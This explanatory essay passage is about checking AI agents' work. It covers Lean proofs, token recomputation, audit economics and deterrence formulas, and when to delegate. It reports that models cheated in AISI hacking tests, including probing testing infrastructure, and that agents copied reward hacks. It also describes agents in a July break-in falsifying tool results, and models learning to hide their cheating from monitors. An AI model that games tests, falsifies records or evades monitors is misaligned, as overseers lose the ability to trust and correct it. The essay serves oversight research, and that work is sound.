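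The Riemann Hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already had the definitions, but other statements rest on definitions that few people have read. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to the Xena blog, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeds, since a garbled definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is a reasonable argument against accidental errors, but it doesn't rule out a definition that someone has weakened to make the proof easier.

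Sometimes the code doesn't even state the theorem people associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture of Lech's that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

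The written argument can also differ from the checked one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and finds that the two proofs do not correspond. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it may repair or replace a faulty step without mentioning it. The theorem can then be true even though the paper's proof is wrong. This matters to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper, though not to an overseer who wants to know only whether the theorem holds.

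DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and they now warn that a flood of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires. This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians lose, but a weaker objection to machine checking for oversight, which aims to find out whether a result is sound without relying on whoever produced it. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which calculations need impractically many steps, came with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the project's own page said no human mathematician had checked it. That would be a reason to withhold judgement if there were only the 70-page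 paper, but with the Lean code, people have to read only the definitions and the statement.

Lean can also check proofs about software. A proof could show that the invoice program returns the correct total for every possible invoice, which no number of test invoices can do. But the programmer would have to define "correct total", and if her definition rounded each item first, Lean would accept 9.99 as correct.

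### Recomputing a model's recorded output

Recomputation can directly test part of an agent's transcript by showing whether a particular model would have written the recorded words. Customers want this check because a company might charge them for one model and run a cheaper version, and developers want it because an intruder might have taken over one of their servers.

To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence every time. Suppose the agent's closing message so far is "The invoice test now". "Passes" scores 2.0 and gets a random 0.1, while "fails" scores 1.5 and gets 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the model writes "passes". A verifier with the model's weights, the seed and the recorded text can repeat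 this calculation for every token on a computer she trusts. If the record contains "fails" here, it doesn't match the calculation. She can check the text faster than the model wrote it, because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate, isolated server for this job. The main servers can then be built for speed and the verification server for security.

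But an honest rerun often gives a slightly different result, because computers round after every addition and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0. In another of the paper's examples, the same short calculation gives 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another.

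These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured the effect on four open models when the verifier checked each token against the recorded text. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed on an honest rerun, but 41% to 87% of complete responses contained at least one difference. A rule that flagged every imperfect match would therefore flag most honest responses on three of the four models.

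One solution is to measure the size of each mismatch. In the example above, a record with "fails" is 0.2 short of the winning total, far more than rounding would normally explain. Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. When the verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip, the standard score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the three models. A monitor that runs for months may also eventually raise a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' method adds up evidence across responses and keeps the chance of this ever happening below a chosen limit, as long as the prompts, model and software stay similar to those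 used to set it up.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed copies of the model's activations, which revealed the 4-bit version after only two tokens. However, this method cannot show on its own that a transcript is genuine, because a forger could write any text, run the right model over it, and submit the resulting activations. They would match perfectly even though the model never chose those words. Checking the choice of tokens against the seed makes this forgery much harder.

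A more ambitious solution is to reproduce the rounding itself. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent noise isn't random. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the work is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the server processes together at each step

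Only the last of these normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were a few older routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

The verifier doesn't need the same kind of chips that did the original work. Badash and colleagues reproduced large matrix products from NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor, and Cankaya did the same for the layers of a small language model. Because the results should match exactly, the verifier doesn't have to tolerate small numerical differences that a forger could exploit. The method is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check a useful random sample from a very large service. Cankaya's emulator doesn't yet cover training or the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use.

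A provider can supply a cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly, which lets a verifier check it without repeating it. Such proofs have taken too long to produce to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation needed by having the provider prove only parts of the calculation. The verifier chooses those parts after the provider has sealed a record of every layer, just as the overseer flips her coins after receiving C. The method has run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* does not claim that proofs of a few parts authenticate the whole.

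All these methods take the model's inputs as given, which limits their use for agents. If someone edited the agent's words after the run, the recomputation would probably expose the change. But it would probably miss most of the false tool results from July, because the model did read those results and produce the recorded responses. To test a tool result, the overseer has to run the command again or find an outside record of what the command did.

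### Repeating an experiment and inspecting the end state

An exact recomputation can also confirm a misleading result. Suppose an agent tries 20 ways of training a model, none of which makes any real difference, and reports the best. If chance varies each measured score with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, the best of the 20 will look almost 1.9 points better on average. The agent did get that score, so recomputing the run with its original seed gives the same number. Repeating the experiment with a new seed and fresh test data will, on average, show no gain. The repeat also has to be independent of anything the agent may have rigged. If it reuses a rigged scoring function, for example, its result will be wrong in the same way. One failed repeat doesn't prove misconduct, since chance can hide a real gain as well as create a false one.

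The end state is often the easiest thing to inspect, as it is after the invoice run. But very different runs can end in the same state. An agent that copied the customer list to another server before it fixed the rounding would leave the same files as one that only fixed the rounding. No test of the invoice program would reveal the transfer, though a gateway's log might.

Even a valid machine-checked proof can come with harmful code. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's writer to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he opened the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

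### Passing a check by cheating

A check on the result works only if doing the task is the only practical way to pass. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model in its analysis sometimes attempted to cheat in AISI's hacking tests, although nobody had prompted them to. In these tests, a model has to find a flag hidden in a simulated system while following set rules. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the task's scope or breaks a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer.

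In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. A scorer that checked only for the right flag would then have marked the task as solved.

AISI found these attempts by having an AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results. The models' own accounts were little help, because the models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked and often wrote no reasoning about it. So even when a model submitted a correct flag, the evaluators still had to read the record of its actions in the transcript to know whether it had cheated.

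Tests that the agent can't see or change, like the programmer's second invoice, reduce this problem. They are harder to arrange when the task involves an open network or when nobody has thought of all the shortcuts. AISI's count is a lower bound, because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning behind it was sound. In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every written step. They trained small models only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then gave them harder ones.

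| Operations in the problem | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

One of their examples shows how an invalid step can still give the right answer. A salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs per manatee, a solution should add the 21 glands to 18. A solution that adds the 21 manatees instead gets the same number from the wrong quantity. On the hardest problems, just over half of the invalid solutions had errors of this general type. These solutions had correct arithmetic and defined every symbol, so only comparing them with the problem revealed the mistake.

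Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on solutions that belonged to other problems. These models still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, while writing reasoning that had nothing to do with the question. A model trained to write no reasoning did slightly better, at 88%. The models with mismatched reasoning succeeded mostly on short problems, and got only about 20% right on problems with 15 operations.

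These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and the problems were synthetic. Puduppully and colleagues don't claim the percentages hold for larger systems, and they note that an invalid written solution doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. But the models had no reason to hide anything and were trained only on valid solutions, so dishonesty isn't needed to explain the result. The rise with difficulty is the most worrying finding, because people are most likely to rely on an AI system's explanation when they can't solve the problem themselves.

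Whether this matters depends on whether the overseer wants to use the answer or the method. A correct answer is enough if she needs the number of organs, but she also has to check the steps if she plans to apply the same method to the next marsh, where there may be 30 manatees.

### Work that has no cheap test

Much of what people want from AI agents has no quick test. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and by then many other things will have affected it. A summary of 500 documents may leave out the important one, and someone has to read the documents to notice. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in AI safety and security research, partly because success there is hard to verify.

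A task can have one outcome that is easy to test and another that isn't. If an agent reports a security flaw in the invoice program, the programmer can try it and see whether it works. If the agent reports that it found none, she would have to search for flaws herself to test that. An agent that searched thoroughly and one that gave up after a minute can deliver the same report, so she can't tell them apart without evidence of what each did.

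## How often to check, what it costs and when not to delegate

Thorough checks usually take a lot of work, so an overseer with thousands of agents can't check every run this way and has to choose how many to check, and which ones. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly with lenders, insurers and tax authorities in mind.

### Which reports to verify

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a contract between two parties when only one can see the outcome. The other learns it only if someone pays for verification.

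Suppose a firm borrows from an investor, and only the firm knows what its project earned. If the repayment depended only on the firm's report, the firm would always report poor earnings. Under the best fixed rule in Townsend's model, the firm pays the same amount whenever nobody verifies its earnings, and verification happens only when earnings are low. An ordinary loan works like this, with bankruptcy as the audit. In an invented example, the firm promises to pay 50. If it earned 90, it pays 50 without an audit. If it reports earning only 30, an auditor examines its books at a cost of 5, the investor takes 20 and the firm keeps 5. A firm that earned 90 gains nothing by reporting 30, because the auditor would find the 90.

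The lesson for an overseer is to concentrate checks on the reports that a dishonest party would most want to make. A dishonest borrower would want to report low earnings, and a dishonest AI agent would usually want to report success. Since most runs end with a report of success, the rule doesn't do much to narrow down which runs to check. It is more useful for reports that let an agent stop working early, such as "this task is impossible" or "I found no security flaws".

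Townsend also showed that checking at random can be better for both parties than any fixed rule. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that, in very general circumstances, a tax authority or insurer should check some reports at random and reward the people it audits and finds truthful.

### How much checking deters misconduct

Suppose an agent gains g from misconduct that nobody detects and loses L if the overseer catches it. She checks each run with probability p, and a check finds misconduct with probability d, the detection rate. She therefore catches misconduct with probability pd, and on average it brings the agent (1 − pd)g − pdL. The agent has no reason to misbehave if this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

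p ≥ g / (d(g + L))

With g = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.5, p must be at least 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, so she has to check at least one run in five. A heavier penalty allows fewer checks. If L is 99, one run in fifty is enough. If L is 1, she has to check every run. If L is below 1, even checking every run won't deter the agent, because the checks miss half the misconduct and the agent still gains from it on average.

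False accusations weaken deterrence because honest agents sometimes suffer the loss too. If checks wrongly accuse 5% of the honest runs they cover, the required rate in the example rises from 20% to about 22%. Rewards of the kind Mookherjee and Png recommend work like a larger penalty, since an agent that gets caught also forfeits the reward. A reward of 10 for passing a check would cut the required rate from 20% to 10%.

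The agent also has to believe that the checks will happen. Once agents behave well, checks find nothing and the overseer is tempted to stop checking to save money, but if she stops, agents have a reason to misbehave again. Mathematicians study such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may break the rules and falsify its data. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe how an inspector can take the lead by announcing a plan and committing to it. According to Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, a party that knows the procedure in advance will comply under reasonable assumptions.

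An overseer who announces how often she checks can still keep secret which runs she will check. Suppose she can check an agent on only one of two days, and the agent can cheat once. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if she catches it, and her checks never miss. If the agent can see whether she has used her check on the first day, her best plan is to check that day with probability 1/3. Cheating on the first day then brings the agent 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also brings 1/3, because the agent can cheat on the second day only if she has already used her check. If the agent can't see whether she has used it, she can choose the day by flipping a coin, and the agent's average gain falls to zero. The July agents shared a message board, so any of them that noticed a check could have told the others.

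When checks are scarce, an overseer can also reduce what there is to gain from cheating. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models someone who divides a resource among many parties but can audit only a few of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much each party receives. For AI agents, the resource might be computing power or access to a company's systems.

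Avenhaus (2004) points out in *Applications of Inspection Games* that when deterrence fails, an inspector wants to detect the violation as soon as possible. With p at 0.2 and d at 0.5, the overseer catches one bad run in ten, so an agent that cheats every time gets away with it nine times on average before she catches it. That may be tolerable for invoices, but not if one bad run can do lasting damage.

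### How many checks it takes to find one bad run

An overseer may also want to find out how common misconduct is, whether or not her checks deter anyone. Suppose that a share q of all runs is bad and she checks n runs at random. Each check finds misconduct with probability qd, because the run has to be bad and the check has to notice. All n checks find nothing with probability (1 − qd)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

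n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qd)

When qd is small, the answer is close to 3 / (qd). The table assumes a price of $300 per check.

| Share of runs that are bad | Checks needed if none miss | Cost | Checks needed if half miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $90,000 | 598 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $900,000 | 5,990 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $9 million | 59,914 | $18 million |

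A developer with 10 million runs needs about the same sample to measure misconduct as one with 100,000. Deterrence, however, requires checking a fixed share of runs. Checking one run in five would cost $6 million for 100,000 runs and $600 million for 10 million. A large developer can therefore afford thorough checks to measure misconduct even when it has too many runs to afford them for deterrence.

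If 2,995 perfect checks find nothing, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs are bad. This holds only for runs like those sampled, and copies of one model tend to misbehave in the same situations. Suppose a model cheats only on impossible tasks, which make up 1 in 5,000 of its tasks, and cheats on half of them. It then cheats on 1 in 10,000 tasks overall, so the overseer would need to check about 30,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the overseer already suspects impossible tasks, five perfect checks of those are enough, because the chance that all five are honest is 1/2^5, or about 3%.

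The $300 price is a rough guide. It comes from the investigation of the July break-in, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits on about 1,300 transcripts. It leaves out the investigators' time, and a check that needs a human expert for a day could cost far more. But the credits also paid for analysing more than 70,000 messages and files and reconstructing the order of events, which a routine check wouldn't need. The transcripts were also far longer than the invoice run's, which might fill a few pages, so checking a short run could cost far less. Even at about $300 a transcript, the analysis missed some of the falsified calls.

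Developers can make expensive checks go further by first screening runs with a cheap monitor. In an invented example, a monitor reads 100,000 runs at $1 each and flags 2,000. The developer then thoroughly examines the flagged runs and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones, at $300 each. The total is $1.6 million, compared with $30 million for examining every run thoroughly. The random sample is worth keeping even though it will seldom find anything, because the monitor reads records that agents may have falsified, and without the sample nobody would know how much it misses.

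Trying one check before budgeting for thousands would show whether anyone can carry it out. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, proposes that regulators pick a single recent case in which an AI system influenced a decision and ask the organisation to reconstruct it from its records. The file should show what the system received and produced, which version was running, where the main inputs came from and who reviewed the result. The essay suggests a 72-hour deadline as a starting point for some kinds of work. If an organisation can't produce the file, nobody could audit its other cases either, though it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. A complete file doesn't prove honesty, because the organisation assembles it from records that may be false.

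### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Theory gives a rate of checking that should deter misconduct, but people may not respond as it predicts. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme funded the projects, which cost about $8,900 on average. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. After the programme had fixed the budgets but before building began, the 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that auditors would certainly come.

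To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten core samples at random places on each finished road. From these they estimated how much material the road contained. They also asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages, so that Olken could compare what the road should have cost with what the village reported spending. Some sand and gravel is always lost during construction. To allow for this, Olken built four short test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and measured how much of the material the engineers could find again.

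In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. Other estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and Olken concludes that it was about 8. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

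Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Olken attributes this to how rarely an audit led to punishment. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which don't prove theft. So in the deterrence formula, d is the chance that a check leads to a penalty, which can be much lower than the chance that it finds something odd. Even when p is 1, misconduct has a positive expected gain unless the penalty L is at least g(1 − d)/d, where g is the gain from misconduct that goes unpunished. If one check in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain. Olken's estimates fit this account, since audits reduced theft most where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

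Some of the misconduct also moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. Audited projects gave more jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, though the officials may have had better reasons for hiring them, such as trusting them to work hard. Even without the extra audits, villages hardly ever overstated prices, which are easy to look up, but they did overstate quantities, which are hard to check without digging up the road.

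Olken also had villagers do the monitoring. Inviting hundreds of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money reduced missing wages but not missing materials. This was probably because the workers had their own pay at stake. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the comments were more favourable and the forms had no measurable effect.

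An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken points out that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the reduction for much less money. The experiment didn't test this and covered only one round of projects. Over a longer period, officials might have learned to bribe the auditors.

### What an AI agent has to lose

It is less clear what a model has to lose than it is for a village head, who can lose an election. The obvious candidate is whatever its training taught it to pursue, such as a passing score. The July agents clearly acted as if failing the test were a loss, spending days trying to fool a scorer that they expected to check every transcript. Deterrence theory treats the detection rate as fixed, but these agents, expecting to be checked, tried to lower it.

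A penalty also can't deter an agent that has nothing left to lose. Some of the July agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen a calculated flag. Wijk and colleagues found that such agents sometimes took part in experiments that put their own tasks at further risk but gave the group useful information. If L is zero, p must be at least 1/d, so even checking every run can't deter an agent unless the checks never miss. Cooperation also increases the gain from cheating. If an agent counts a cheat that works for a hundred others as a gain of 100 and stands to lose only 9, no rate of checking is enough at d = 0.5.

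Developers can do more than give a model a failing score. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and stopped its own researchers from using it. This protects people whatever the model's goals, but it deters other models only if they know about it, aim to avoid being switched off and expect the same treatment. A model with that aim might also have a stronger reason to hide its misconduct.

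*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on what agents do after seeing a cheat rejected. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to bypass tests, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Before submitting, agents could read a file showing their teammates' code, and Vaid varied how a cheat was labelled in that file. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

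| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates and no cheat | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them may not mean much. The AI reviewer was accurate and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, nearly all after seeing that cheat marked as rejected.

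The experiments aren't a clean test of whether penalties work on AI agents. In most of them, the system automatically rejected any code that failed the visible tests, including honest code. An agent whose cheat was rejected was therefore no worse off than one that had submitted a correct solution, so L was close to zero. The line about the audit mentioned an unspecified penalty, but it also withdrew the approval that many agents had cited as their reason for copying, so either could have caused the drop from 96% to 68%.

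A rejected cheat also shows other agents how to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because they treat acceptance as permission and because the record gives them working code. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the code where everyone can read it. Overseers might therefore do better to also remove the cheat from the shared record, although Vaid hasn't tested this. An early warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

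Some models may not need to be deterred from cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The result may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

There is little evidence so far that the threat of a check deters AI agents as it deterred Indonesian officials. But finding a fault is more useful with AI agents than with people, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. If a check finds that the model cheats on impossible tasks, the developer can correct or withdraw every copy at once, whereas catching one corrupt village head doesn't make the others honest. Random checks of AI agents may therefore be worth paying for mainly because of what they find.

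### Why training on a check can teach concealment

When a check finds misbehavior, the most direct response is to train the model not to repeat it. This is risky because training rewards whatever passes the check, which includes well-hidden cheating as well as honest work.

Suppose a model is honest in 60% of its runs, cheats openly in 30% and disguises its cheating in 10%. A check catches 90% of the open cheating and 10% of the disguised cheating. The developer discards every run the check flags, trains the model to behave like the rest, and then repeats the process.

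| Stage | Honest | Open cheating | Disguised cheating | Runs flagged | Share of cheating caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 28% | 70% |
| After one round | 83% | 4% | 13% | 5% | 30% |
| After two rounds | 88% | 0.4% | 12% | 1.6% | 13% |

The training reduces cheating from 40% of runs to about 12%. But flags fall by 94%, so a developer who judged progress by flags would think the problem had almost disappeared. Most of the remaining cheating is the kind the check is worst at finding, and this kind has become slightly more common. Real training doesn't discard runs so neatly. Its results might be better than the table suggests if the model learns to avoid cheating in general, or worse, because disguised cheating can score higher than honest work on a hard task.

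Experiments have produced this effect, including the one by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to write reasoning that hid their cheating. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which penalising only a model's final actions led it to conceal its reasoning, even on tasks it hadn't trained on. So a developer can't fully avoid the problem just by leaving the written reasoning out of the score.

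These results are a reason to keep at least one good check out of training. Suppose the developer in the example has another check that catches half of all cheating, open or disguised, and never trains on its findings. That check flags 20% of runs before training, 8% after one round and 6% after two. Its flags fall by about 70%, in line with the real decline in cheating. The developer could compare this with the 94% fall on the other check and see that some of the cheating was now disguised.

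Similarly, the audits in Olken's experiment were meant to change behaviour, and villagers knew they were coming. The engineers' survey was meant to measure behaviour, so nobody told the villagers about it until the engineers arrived to dig, and Olken didn't share its findings with the auditors. From the audit reports alone, he couldn't have told whether villages were stealing less or keeping better receipts.

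Keeping a check out of training becomes hard once the check finds a problem, as it eventually will. If the developer retrains the model until the check finds nothing, it has indirectly trained against the check. Choosing the best of 20 versions by their results on the check has a similar effect, though probably a weaker one. It is safer to find the cause and fix that. If the check reveals cheating on impossible tasks, for example, the developer can remove such tasks from training, or reward the model for reporting them, without penalising the particular runs that the check flagged.

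This still means the developer can make less immediate use of its best check, which is a real drawback when a model is misbehaving now. It also doesn't guarantee that the check stays accurate, since training against one monitor can help a model evade others. The reserved check should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the checks used in training. If training penalises what a monitor finds in transcripts, for example, the developer could reserve a comparison with outside records.

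### When to keep the task

An overseer who knows roughly what a check costs and how much it misses can decide whether to delegate a task at all. A task is not worth handing over when its value is below the cost of checking plus the expected harm that the check would miss. Let V be what she gains by using an agent instead of the next best option, c the cost of a check, q the chance of misconduct or serious error, and H the harm if nobody catches it. If she checks every run, she should refuse to delegate when:

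V < c + q(1 − d)H

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how the answer can change with the task.

| Task | V | c | q | d | H | Checking plus missed harm | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the invoice program | $200 | $1 | 1% | 0.95 | $2,000 | $2 | Yes |
| Search the program for security flaws | $2,000 | $300 | 5% | 0.5 | $50,000 | $1,550 | Yes, narrowly |
| Judge whether a new AI model is safe to release | $100,000 | $50,000 | 5% | 0.2 | $10 million | $450,000 | No |

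In the last case, the overseer should refuse to delegate even if checking required no resources, because the check misses most of what could go wrong. Putting more resources into checks helps only if they then detect more.

If she checks only a share p of the runs, the right-hand side becomes pc + q(1 − pd)H. If q is fixed, an extra check is worth making whenever c is less than qdH, so she should check either every run or none. Checking a few runs at random makes sense because q is not fixed or known in advance. Random checks can lower q by deterring agents or by leading the developer to correct the model, and she can use the results to estimate q roughly.

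The rule assumes that the check comes before the harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, a check the next day can't restore them. For such actions, the overseer should count all of qH, not only the part a check would miss. She may be able to reduce H instead by having the agent work on a copy of the records, or draft payments for a person to send. The agent can still do much of the same work this way.

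For very large harms, no realistic amount of sampling can show that q is low enough. Suppose a task is worth $1,000 and one undetected failure would cost $100 million. To keep the expected harm below the value of the task, failures have to be rarer than 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 perfect checks that all find no failure, or $90 million at $300 each. The overseer needs some other reason to expect safe behaviour, such as permissions that make the failure impossible.

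The strongest objection to the rule is that nobody knows q, d or H for the tasks that matter most. Overseers can estimate d with planted tests, but models may recognise them, and H for an unprecedented failure is a guess. Still, people who delegate a task without estimating these numbers are acting as if the total were below V. When an overseer has no evidence that a check works, the cautious choice is to set d to zero and see whether the task is still worth delegating. Refusing to delegate also has risks, because the alternative to an agent is often a person, who also makes mistakes and sometimes cheats. Estimates of V should include those risks.

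The answer also depends on whose losses go into H. If a company gains all the value of a task while its customers bear most of the harm, it has a reason to delegate work that the customers would not give the agent.

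## Whether the checker is independent

The company that gains from delegating a task is often also the one that estimates the risk, so its customers may want someone else to check. Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee a reliable check. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), Trager distinguishes developers who question a system they control from verifiers who are told about a system by whoever controls it. A gateway's log helps developers because the agent can't change it, but it is weaker evidence for an outsider because the developer can edit it or hand over only part of it.

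A checker can lack independence in four separate ways:

- Evidence: the party under oversight supplies or controls what the checker sees, as when Wirecard chose the trustee that vouched for its cash.
- Money: the checker loses income, or something else it values, by reporting bad news.
- Scope: the party under oversight decides which questions the checker may ask and what it may publish.
- Error: the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the party it checks, or as the other checkers.

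A university laboratory that takes no fee is financially independent, but it may still see only the files that the company chose. Two monitors built on the same model may both miss the same thing, even when the evidence is excellent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects a checker's independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must send the regulator a yearly pollution audit by a private firm. Each plant normally chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants for two years. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors'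 pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

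Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new ones. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

The deterrence formula helps to explain why the measures work well together. Suppose an auditor earns 100 a year from a plant and expects to keep the work for five years if its reports are favourable. An honest bad report then costs it 500. If engineers re-measure one reading in five and always notice a false one, the penalty for a false report has to be at least 2,000 to deter it. If random assignment removes the repeat business, and lying is worth only 50 in saved effort, a penalty of 200 is enough. (All these figures are invented.)

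The experiment introduced all its measures at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Two conditions in Gujarat may also be missing for AI. First, the regulator could punish a plant that an honest auditor reported, which gave plants a reason to clean up. Second, the engineers could measure the same chimney again. An overseer can repeat parts of an AI audit, for instance by having a second team review a random sample of the transcripts, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether the risk from a model is "low".

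### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The three investigators of the July break-in took no payment from OpenAI apart from the API credits. They had much less control over the scope. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and the agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. Wijk and colleagues list what this left out:

- whether the misconduct was part of a broader pattern
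- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate

The dates also excluded the days after July 13, when agents went further into OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

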